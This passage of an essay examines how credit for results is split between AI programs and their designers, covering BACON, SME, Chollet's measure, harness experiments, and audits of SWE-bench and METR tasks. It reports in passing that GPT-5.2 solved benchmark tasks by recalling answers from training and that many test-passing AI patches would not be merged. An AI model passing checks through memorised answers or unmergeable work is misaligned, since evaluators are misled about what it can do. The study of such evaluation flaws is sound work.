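Finding the formula is hard even for someone who has the right two columns, since nine of the 14 participants didn't come close. BACON deserves credit for finding it. But the participants had the same help as the program, so their results don't rebut the objection about choosing the variables. If anything, they support it, because someone who doesn't know what the numbers are or why they matter can find the law in a laboratory, provided that another person has picked out the columns.

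Choosing variables can be easy for a program when they are already in the table. If the table had ten columns instead of two, a computer could try all 45 pairs. It would also need more rows, because with only three planets and many possible formulas, some would look constant by chance. Coming up with a quantity that nobody has recorded is harder, because a longer search through the table won't produce it.

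In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, BACON's developers Bradshaw, Langley and Simon also studied what happens when the program receives some theory along with the data. They worked on Black's law, which concerns the temperature that two bodies reach when they exchange heat. One approach used the assumption that the law has a symmetrical form, and another used the assumption that something is conserved. Both assumptions are task-specific structure, though a physicist would also bring them to the problem.

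### The Structure-Mapping Engine

The other main target of Chalmers and colleagues was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), an analogy program that Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner described in 1989. SME is based on Gentner's theory that a good analogy matches the relations between things rather than the things' own properties. For example, an atom is like the solar system because electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, even though an electron looks nothing like a planet.

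SME compares two descriptions, each a set of formal statements. In a simplified version of the atom example, the first description is that the sun attracts the planet, that the sun is heavier than the planet, and that these two facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. The second is that the nucleus attracts the electron, that the nucleus is heavier, and that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

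1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as the two "attracts" statements.
2. It discards inconsistent pairings. Each item may have only one partner, and if two statements match, the things they are about must match as well. The sun therefore goes with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.
3. It combines the remaining pairs into a few overall mappings and prefers those that match a connected system of relations.
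4. It copies over whatever is missing from the second description. Here it infers that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve.

The critics objected to the descriptions. A passage from their paper, quoted in *FAME* (2023), says that people had set up the representations so that the common structure "is immediately apparent". If the person describing the atom had written "orbits" where the person describing the solar system wrote "revolves around", SME wouldn't have paired those two statements in step 1. Whoever described the solar system also chose which few facts about the sun to include. Chalmers and colleagues concluded that the people who wrote SME's published examples had the analogies in mind, at least to some extent.

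Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that the descriptions usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so SME has to select a mapping from many candidates. Some descriptions were also much larger than those in the critics' own program, and some were generated by other programs for other purposes.

Their main example is PHINEAS, Falkenhainer's program for learning physical theories. It received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick in cold water, but it had no theory of heat, so its simulator couldn't explain the changes. PHINEAS then searched a library of explained cases and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched the two behaviours, pairing temperature with pressure, and PHINEAS used the match to propose a new process resembling liquid flow. It still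 had to work out what corresponded to the liquid and what path the flow took.

PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim that SME needs tailored descriptions. SME performed the same operation whether a person or a program wrote its input, and in PHINEAS the matching helped to build a new representation. The example is weaker evidence that the larger system worked without structure supplied by people. People had written the physical theories behind the simulator, PHINEAS received a qualitative description of the brick's behaviour, and its library contained a case of liquid flow.

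The critics' alternative was Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" changes to "abd". According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Copycat builds its descriptions of the strings while mapping one onto the other, and each process affects the other. For example, it might come to treat "abc" as a run of successive letters because that helps it compare "abc" with "ijk".

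Copycat builds some of the descriptions that SME's users had to write themselves. Its designers made this manageable by choosing a very small world, in which letters have a fixed order and little else about them matters. Chalmers and colleagues defended that choice by arguing that perception in the real world was still too hard to model. The defence is reasonable, but both approaches left out most of the real world, because SME's users wrote only short descriptions of it and Copycat's designers replaced it with the alphabet.

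Forbus and colleagues agreed that building representations and using them happen together, but they disagreed that the two are inseparable. They thought researchers could learn something by studying the matching alone. Their position is more helpful for dividing credit, because if nobody can separate the two processes even in principle, it makes little sense to ask how much of an analogy came from the description and how much from the matching.

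Some later researchers wrote less by hand by generating the descriptions from sketches or simulators. Peter Turney points out in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) that this didn't always remove the human work, since the sketching system drew on a knowledge base with more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts. But people had written that knowledge base for general use, so it is much less likely that they included a concept to produce one particular analogy. Turney's own program needs only two lists of the things to be matched. Even then, the person who writes the lists decides what the analogy is about, for example by putting "sun" and "planet" on one list and leaving out "comet".

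### What reading a program leaves open

Critics could inspect all these programs because people had written down every concept and rule. Inspection showed that a person chose the columns in BACON's data and that Lenat gave Eurisko its first fleet, but not how much each contribution affected the results.

Counting the rules that designers supply can't measure how much a program depends on them. For Eurisko's work in mathematics, Lenat, Woody Bledsoe and Simon condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50, and Eurisko still reproduced many of AM's results. The new rules were more general, so this doesn't prove that the missing ones were useless.

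Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure on similar grounds. He wrote that it had behaved in new and interesting ways, but that follow-up studies hadn't established why it succeeded or failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had seemed likely to lead to automated super-mathematicians, which never appeared, and that Lenat was unusual in going back to explain its problems. Haase reimplemented Lenat's work in a program called CYRANO, and to do so he had to specify parts of the design that the originals had left implicit.

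Researchers could have tested the other programs by running Eurisko without Lenat's reviews, giving BACON a table with twenty irrelevant columns, or asking two people who had never heard of the analogy to describe the atom and the solar system separately for SME.

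## Methods for separating the model's contribution from the designer's

Each of those tests would change one piece of human help and run the program again. This is easy to do with language models, since an evaluator can swap the model or the harness and repeat the same tasks. But evaluators can only use such a comparison to divide the credit once they have defined which contributions count as the designer's and which as the model's.

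### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A program may play chess well because its programmers knew a lot about chess, or because it practised on more games than any person could play. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks descended from Chollet's paper, says that developers with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can raise a system's skill, which hides how well the system itself generalizes.

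Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success on tasks that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with an extra disc would be new to the General Problem Solver (GPS), but not to a user who had already worked out that the largest disc should come first. If GPS solved it, that would show only system-centric generalization.

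His formal measure rewards a system for reaching a skill with little help. For a single task it is, in outline:

(value of the skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The last three terms are relative to the amount of information in the solution, which Chollet defines as the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing once you have the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If that program already solves the real task, the difficulty is zero.
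- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is the useful information that the system receives during training, on the same scale.

Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the training examples leave 60 of those bits open, so the generalization difficulty is 0.6. One system starts with 10 bits of the solution and receives 20 more in training. If we ignore the value of the skill, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. A second system reaches the same skill, but its programmers built in 50 bits and training supplied 10, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1. An ordinary benchmark would rate the two systems equally. The full measure averages this quantity over many tasks and over the training histories that could lead to the skill.

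Nobody can calculate the measure for a real system, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program. It is more useful as a list of things to control. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), controls priors by relying only on a stated set, which he chose to be as close as possible to what people are born with.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to this definition in question-and-answer form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough for dividing credit between designer and model, because the division depends on how much help the system needed, not on whether the rest should be called "intelligence".

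### Where the system ends

A harder objection is that the boundary between the system and its builders depends on what "the system" means. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and then from practice tasks and rewards that people chose. If the system is the finished model, all of this counts as priors, and the people who supplied it are among the builders. If the system is the learning algorithm, the same text counts as experience, and whatever structure the algorithm extracted from it counts as the system's contribution. Chollet observes that developer-aware generalization is the same as system-centric generalization if one treats the developer as part of the system.

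*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a simulated home called ALFWorld. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and calls tools to carry out requests such as "Put a plate on the coffee table". With a plain harness, the model completed 7.4% of the test tasks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, it completed 81.0% with the same harness and no advice added to the prompt. The researchers supplied 3,553 household tasks and a reward signal, and the model learned the rest by practising.

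The harness contributed nothing to that rise of 73.6 points if the system is the trained model, but the practice tasks and the reward were outside help if the system is the untrained model. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A buyer who will use the trained agent on these same tasks can reasonably count the training as part of the system. Someone who wants to predict how the agent would handle unfamiliar work has to ask how closely the training resembled the test.

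The harness raises the same difficulty. An evaluator can treat it as part of the system, so the advice it contains counts as prior knowledge, or as part of the task, so the advice makes the task easier. A report can't support a claim about "the model" unless it states which choice the evaluator made.

### Two models and two harnesses

Once the boundary is fixed, the simplest way to separate the model's contribution from the designer's is to run two models in each of two harnesses. The four scores are *a* (weak model, plain harness), *b* (strong model, plain harness), *c* (weak model, rich harness) and *d* (strong model, rich harness).

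Kim and colleagues tested three versions of a harness. The plain version describes each tool in one line, for example "Move to a receptacle". The middle version adds a list of the tools that would currently work, which the researchers obtained from the simulator. The rich version also states what the agent is carrying and explains more fully when each tool works, how it interacts with other tools and what part it plays in completing tasks. Explaining a tool's part in completing tasks adds task-specific structure. Stating what the agent is carrying is closer to general bookkeeping, since the agent could have learned this by calling an inventory tool.

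These are the success rates before any extra training, in per cent, on 274 test tasks:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | *a* = 7.4 | *c* = 29.0 | *c* − *a* = 21.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | *b* = 28.1 | *d* = 68.3 | *d* − *b* = 40.2 |
| Gain from the model | *b* − *a* = 20.7 | *d* − *c* = 39.3 | |

The rich harness was worth 21.6 points to the weaker model and 40.2 to the stronger one. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

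(*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *a*) = *d* − *b* − *c* + *a* = 18.6

An interaction of zero would mean that the harness raises both models' scores by the same number of points. Here the interaction is large and positive, and Kim and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more from an informative harness.

The conclusion that strong models are better at using help holds in percentage points but not in odds (successes divided by failures). The rich harness multiplies GPT-5 Mini's odds of success by about 5.5 and Qwen2.5-7B's by about 5.1. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, goes from 1.3% to 13.9%, which multiplies its odds by about twelve. Percentage points are the better unit for someone who cares how many tasks get done, but a claim that strong models are better at *using* help should hold on both scales.

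In this comparison, "the model" also includes its settings, not just its weights. GPT-5 Mini ran with high reasoning effort and could write answers of up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), while the researchers trained the Qwen models with a limit of 1,024. None of the three models was close to the frontier in 2026, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

### Shapley shares and the choice of baseline

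Moving from the weak model in the plain harness to the strong model in the rich one adds *d* − *a* = 60.9 points. The harness's share of that gain depends on the order of the two upgrades. The harness adds 21.6 points if it is upgraded first and 40.2 if it is upgraded after the model. The model adds the rest, which is 39.3 points in the first case and 20.7 in the second.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to settle such cases in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a group whose members are worth more together than apart. Each member receives the average of what it adds over all possible orders. With two members, that gives:

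- harness: ½[(*c* − *a*) + (*d* − *b*)] = ½(21.6 + 40.2) = 30.9 points
- model: ½[(*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*)] = ½(20.7 + 39.3) = 30.0 points

The shares add up to 60.9, as they should, but they may not justify reporting that the harness contributed half of the total.

Subtracting one share from the other leaves *c* − *b*, so the harness gets the larger share exactly when the weak model in the rich harness outscores the strong model in the plain one. Here the two scores are 29.0 and 28.1. The method also splits the 18.6-point interaction equally between the model and the harness. That split is a convention rather than an experimental result, because those points appear only when the strong model and the rich harness are combined.

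The shares also depend on which weak model is used as the baseline. In the table below, the baseline changes while GPT-5 Mini and both harnesses stay fixed.

| Baseline | Harness, points | Model, points | Harness as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 30.0 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 40.6 | 39% |
| No model (0% in both harnesses) | 20.1 | 48.2 | 29% |

If the comparison model were almost as good as GPT-5 Mini, the harness's share would be close to 100%, because the two models would hardly differ. The choice of plain harness also matters. Starting from the middle harness with Qwen2.5-7B attributes 25.1 points to the harness and 27.1 to the model, making the model's contribution the larger one.

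These figures are all correct, but a share means very little without its baseline. The four scores are more informative, and so is the direct effect of the harness on the model in question. On these tasks, replacing the plain harness with the rich one raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 28.1% to 68.3%, a comparison that doesn't depend on any weaker model.

Splitting the harness into parts takes more runs. Moving from the middle harness to the rich one raised GPT-5 Mini's score by 37.3 points, but that step changed both the tool descriptions and the line about the carried object. Separating their effects would take a run with each change alone. A harness with *n* parts has 2^*n* combinations, so calculating exact Shapley shares for ten parts requires testing 1,024 combinations. Evaluators usually remove one part at a time instead. This can understate the value of parts that do the same job, because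 removing either one changes little while the other remains.

### More models, more harnesses and repeated runs

With more than two of each, an evaluator can describe every score as an overall average plus an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, an interaction and noise, and then measure how much each contributes to the spread of the scores. Statisticians call these contributions variance components. (Experiments that cross many models with many harnesses come later.)

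Kim and colleagues tested each of three models with each of three harnesses, which gives nine scores. If the spread is measured by summing the squared distances from the average score, models account for 61% of it, harnesses for 31% and their interaction for 8%. Without Qwen2.5-3B, a weak model, the shares become 43%, 50% and 7%, so harnesses account for more than models. The models' share is larger when the tested models vary more. The three models and three harnesses were chosen by hand and are not a fair sample, so the percentages don't describe models and harnesses in general.

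The harness's effect also varies by task. The rich harness raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate by 17 points on requests to clean something and put it away, and by 63 points on requests to cool something. The average gain of 40.2 points therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the benchmark contains.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. Kim and colleagues ran the Qwen models three times in each condition but GPT-5 Mini only once, because of cost. With 274 tasks, a single success rate near 30% or 70% has a standard error of just under 3 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4. The 2.9 points that GPT-5 Mini gained from the middle harness could therefore easily be chance, but the 40.2 points from the rich harness could not. The interaction has a standard error of about 5, so its plausible range is roughly 9 to 28 points.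 The gap of 0.9 between the Shapley shares is far too small to rank the harness above the model.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the noise from the model's own variability. Finding out how the result would change with other household tasks requires testing new ones.

### A ladder of increasing help

The two-by-two design compares two amounts of help. A ladder of several amounts can show how much help a model needs before it succeeds.

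Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, suggest a ladder with five rungs: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, a skill card that the agent can execute, and a scripted pipeline. They argue that researchers should report results along such a ladder instead of giving a single number, because an open instruction tests whether the agent can discover a method, while a scripted pipeline tests whether it can carry out and adapt somebody else's method.

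Their experiments used a related but different set of five conditions. The agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. The training procedure and the eight benchmarks used for scoring were fixed. The agent could make ten submissions per session. It saw the scores after each one and could then revise its selection, and its best submission counted. Training on the whole pool raised the average score from 28.8 to 37.1, and the researchers expressed each result as a percentage of that gain. The table gives the results for Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Its last column shows how often the agent moved to a different type of strategy.

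| Condition | What people added | Mean share of full gain | Attempts with a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Task, rules and commands | 59% | 27% |
| Data strategies | A list of eight kinds of strategy | 60% | 43% |
| Research papers | Optional summaries of published methods | 58% | 38% |
| Self-research | A rule that each change must follow from recorded evidence | 49% | 34% |
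| Adapt papers | A rule that each attempt must adapt a published method | 63% | 67% |

With optional help, the agent named more ambitious strategies in its plans but mostly went on adjusting how many examples came from each source. Requiring it to adapt a published method changed the selections themselves. More help wasn't always better, since the self-research rule led the agent to give more careful reasons but get worse results.

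One session under the adapt-papers rule produced the best selection in the comparison, with a score of 34.9. The agent's first five adaptations did worse than a random selection. The sixth, based on a published method called EL2N, chose the examples on which the untrained model made the largest errors, and did much better. In the ninth, the agent also removed the 5% of examples with the largest errors in the answers, because it suspected many of those answers were garbled. The resulting selection beat two published methods that had ten times as many examples to work with.

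Kang and colleagues write that the agent composed this policy "without human design input". That is fair for the final recipe, since nobody told the agent to combine those two steps. But people had collected the papers, used a model to turn them into instructions, banned a list of easy tricks, and required the agent to move between categories of method before repeating one. The agent chose among known methods and made a useful addition. An agent with the open prompt never reached this type of strategy in the sessions the paper describes.

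The score of 34.9 also reflects selection. The agent kept the best of ten attempts after seeing their results on the same benchmarks used for the final score, and the researchers then highlighted the best session. This oracle selection gives an upper limit. The mean under this rule was 34.0, against 33.7 for the open prompt, but individual sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so the average advantage is uncertain.

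The study's ladder has other limits. The stricter conditions combine several rules, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which one mattered. Even the bottom rung provides some structure, since the open prompt sets out a loop of inspecting the data, proposing a policy, training, evaluating and taking notes, and mentions filtering and scoring as options. Scores kept rising on average in sessions of up to 50 attempts, so a comparison after ten may partly show how quickly the help gets an agent to a good strategy, rather than whether the agent would have found one alone.

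### A weak or random solver in the same harness

A harness may do so much of the work that almost any solver would succeed in it. Evaluators can test for this by replacing the model with a solver that contributes little or nothing.

In the data-curation study, random selection is the baseline. Training the same way on 10,000 randomly chosen examples recovers 37% of the full gain on average, compared with the agent's 59%. Since the agent could keep the best of ten attempts, the fairer comparison is with the best of ten random selections, which recovers 45%. Roughly speaking, 37 of the agent's 59 percentage points come from training on any 10,000 examples, another 8 from having ten tries, and 14 from the agent's choices.

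The control needs the same opportunities as the model, or the comparison will overstate the model's contribution. For the household tasks, a good control would be a program that picks at random from the list of tools that currently work. If it completed many tasks, much of the planning would already be built into the list.

A high score from a weak solver is strong evidence that success comes mostly from the harness. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the solver may be too weak to use the help. On requests to put away two objects, Qwen2.5-3B completed none of the tasks in any of the three harnesses. Yet the rich harness raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 17.1% to 61.0% on the same requests, a benefit that the Qwen control alone would have missed. Resolution provers were likewise too weak to use the colours of the chessboard. A set of solvers of different strengths is therefore a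 better control than a single weak one.

### Tasks that nobody prepared for

New tasks address a different worry, that designers unintentionally built the answers into the system or the harness. Chollet argues that a test of general ability must use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, and ARC Prize likewise refers to problems that a system's creators did not anticipate.

Holding back some tasks for testing isn't enough to separate the model's contribution from the designer's. ALFWorld's 274 test tasks are separate from its training tasks, but they belong to the same six types, and everyone who writes a harness for it knows those types. A good score on them shows system-centric generalization, which is the ability to handle tasks the system hasn't encountered, even if its designers anticipated them.

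Kim and colleagues made a larger change after training, replacing the thirteen tools with five that did the same jobs under different names. "Go", for example, became one option of a tool called "ReceptacleControl". The copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained in the plain harness fell from 81.0% to 33.2%, and most of its calls were malformed, often because it invented tool names. The untrained model scored 13.5% with the new tools, so some of the training carried over. A copy trained in the rich harness fell much less, from 86.9% to 69.6%.

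This is useful evidence that the plain-harness training taught the model a particular set of commands along with the household tasks. The rich-harness result is harder to attribute because both training and the test included fuller descriptions written by people. Those descriptions may have taught the model to read tool descriptions, or they may simply have continued to help it.

Even a completely new task can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because the model attempts the task using the harness. If the harness contains general advice that happens to fit the task, the designer still deserves part of the credit. A task also stops being new once developers have seen it, or have seen enough scores to guess what it is like.

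### The same help given to people

People can serve as another control. If most people solve a problem easily with the designer's help and rarely without it, that help contains much of the solution. Qin and Simon ran a control of this kind by giving people BACON's two columns of numbers, and most still failed to find Kepler's law.

Comparing a model with people is fair only if the people receive everything the model receives. Five published methods for selecting training data recovered between 39% and 58% of the full gain with 10,000 examples, compared with the agent's 59%. But those methods select data once, while the agent revised its selection after seeing benchmark scores. A fair comparison would give a data specialist the same terminal, paper summaries and ten submissions that the agent had.

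People also have knowledge that changes how much a harness helps them. An adult already knows how a fridge works, so the rich household harness would add very little to a human score that was already near 100%. That small gain would show that most adults already know what the harness supplies, but not that the harness did little for GPT-5 Mini.

### Recording who did what

All these methods require evaluators to know what help the model received, and often they don't. According to Kim and colleagues, most earlier studies on ALFWorld used a harness that listed every feasible tool call at every step, and rarely mentioned this as an assumption. That is more help than Kim and colleagues' own rich harness gives. Kang and colleagues argue that papers should describe scaffolds as rigorously as they describe models.

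Their own benchmark saves the script, the selected data, the scores and the agent's notes for every attempt. From these records, they discovered that the agent's plans were more adventurous than its selections. Sorting the records took judgement, though, and Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent, did the labelling. The researchers describe the labels as diagnostic, not as ground truth.

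When people step in during a run, the log should also record who intervened, when, and what they wrote. In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a standard form of disclosure for mathematics. Its interaction cards document how people and an AI system worked together on a result, and its autonomy levels grade how independently the system worked. Reporting results separately for different harnesses, as with ARC-AGI-3, is another form of disclosure.

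Cards and autonomy levels would make it much harder to describe a collaboration as the work of a model alone. They would also have helped with Eurisko, where readers have to rely on Lenat's own estimate of his share. But a record of the help doesn't measure how much the help contributed. Fifty messages asking a model to check its work again may contribute less than one short hint such as "colour the squares", which supplies most of the chessboard proof. An autonomy level based on the number of interventions would rate the model that received the hint as more autonomous, even when the hint contributed more.

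Disclosure usually starts when the run starts, so it can omit the months engineers spent adjusting the harness beforehand. It can also omit unpublished attempts. If a team runs a system on 200 open problems and writes a card for each of the three it solved, every card may be accurate, but readers would still need to know about the other 197.

A detailed log is most useful for designing experiments. For example, if a person sent the model a hint about colouring at step 40, an evaluator can restart the model from step 39 many times without the hint and count how often it still finds the proof.

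## What benchmark tasks settle in advance

The log of a run doesn't include the help that designers wrote into the task beforehand, but an auditor can easily identify it by reading the task's files and listing the decisions that the solver no longer has to make. Software benchmarks have been among the most closely examined, because a mismatch between their instructions and their tests can make a correct answer fail.

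### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark converts that history into tasks.

1. The benchmark's builders pick an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) that somebody has already resolved on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
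2. They find the pull request that resolved it, which is the package of changes a programmer proposed to the project, along with its tests.
3. They give the model the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model doesn't see the tests.
4. The model's change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

Before a model receives the task, people have noticed the fault, agreed it was worth fixing, shown that a fix exists and written a test for it. The person who wrote the issue determines how much more help the model gets. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, considers the setup realistic because the model receives what a project maintainer would see.

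Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and to filter out those with vague descriptions, unfair tests or unreliable setups. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, or 29% of those reviewed. Discarding vaguely described tasks leaves a set that is better specified on average, even without rewriting any descriptions.

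The filter missed many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which means at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

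One faulty task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required unstated details like this. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the task description covered only one.

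Some models got past these obstacles by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, so it got the missing detail from training rather than by inferring it from the issue. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

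### What SWE-bench Pro adds to the issue

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) chose larger tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro*. The original programmers changed 107 lines across four files on average. The researchers also rewrote the task descriptions, because some originals contained almost nothing. One read only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten version explains what goes wrong, how to reproduce it and what should happen instead.

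Each task comes with a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the tests. If the solution involves new functions or classes, an interface section also gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs.

The worked example in the paper concerns Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. Its import tool looks up missing details on Amazon and another database, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. These are some of the decisions the text makes for the solver:

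| Where it appears | What the solver learns | What the solver no longer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Use Google Books when the Amazon lookup fails or only a 13-digit ISBN is available | Which remedy to choose for the missing data |
| Requirements | Add `google_books` to a named list in a named file | Where the import system keeps its approved sources |
| Requirements | If one ISBN brings back several books, log a warning and skip it | What to do with ambiguous results |
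| Interface | Write one function to fetch a record, one to convert it and one to queue it for import | How to divide the work |
| Interface | Create a general class for lookup workers and base the Amazon worker on it | How to reorganise the existing code |

Deng and colleagues write that the requirements specify behaviour without prescribing how to implement it. That is fair for the contents of each function, which the agent still has to write and fit into a large unfamiliar program. But the interface shows how to divide the fix into functions, which the original programmer had to work out while making it.

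The added text mixes two kinds of information. No solver could guess the exact label `google_books`, so stating it repairs the task, as supplying a missing file path would. But a competent engineer could have thought of separating fetching from converting, so stating that structures part of the problem for the solver.

As with the early discovery programs, a reader can't tell from the task how much this help raised the score. Deng and colleagues tested the effect by removing the requirements and the interface. Both models' scores fell by roughly two-thirds, GPT-5's from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know which names to use.

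That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it removed the names and the decomposition together, and losing either could lower the score. Engineers could separate the two effects by reading the solutions that agents wrote without the added text and judging whether they worked. Deng and colleagues state that their standard setting measures the ability to carry out a repair from detailed instructions, not to resolve ambiguity.

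The extra text didn't make the tasks reliable, either. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

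Overly strict tests and missing requirements can lower a score by failing good solutions, while weak tests can raise it by passing incomplete ones. OpenAI also found misleading prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. None of its four main categories of fault covers prompts that give away too much. An audit for broken tasks looks for obstacles to a correct solution, so a task could pass it even if its designers had already structured most of the problem.

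*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) moves some of this information out of the opening instructions. It takes 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two similar benchmarks, which fully specify the work at the start, and turns them into conversations with a simulated user who has the requirements.

### Messy tasks and usable work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, all scored automatically. Even a long task can come with many decisions already made. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. In ordinary work, somebody would first have to find out that the program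 was too slow and that custom code was the right remedy.

To see how much such tasks differ from real work, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

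In transcripts of failed runs, agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for relevant information. This fits the idea that models benefit from having a problem laid out for them. But the study compared different tasks, not messier and tidier versions of the same task. The messiness factors also include limited resources, which can make a task harder however well it is structured. The result shows that success falls as messiness rises, but not how much a tidy description raises the success rate.

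Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be because some half-hour tasks have more steps than two-minute ones without leaving more for the solver to figure out, but the reanalysis doesn't test that explanation.

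METR has also checked whether code that passes automatic tests is usable. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers read 15 of its solutions closely and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

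The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used better-qualified judges. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

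METR does not treat this gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for later models.

The gap shows that SWE-bench's tests don't check whether code is readable or follows the project's conventions, so the benchmark settles in advance that neither counts toward the score. Maintainers expect contributors to pick up these standards from the surrounding code, as part of working out what the problem requires.

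### Questions with one short answer

Automatic checking is easiest when a problem has one correct answer that a program can compare with the solver's. This affects which problems get into a benchmark and how their writers phrase them.

The chessboard with two opposite corners missing shows how making a problem easier to mark can change what it tests. "Prove that 31 dominoes can't cover it" needs a grader who can judge a proof. "Can 31 dominoes cover it?" is easy to mark, but a solver that guesses will be right half the time. "What is the largest number of dominoes that fit?" is also easy to mark, and its answer, 30, is harder to guess. But a program can reach 30 by placing dominoes until no more fit, so a correct answer doesn't show that the solver found the colouring argument for why 31 is impossible.

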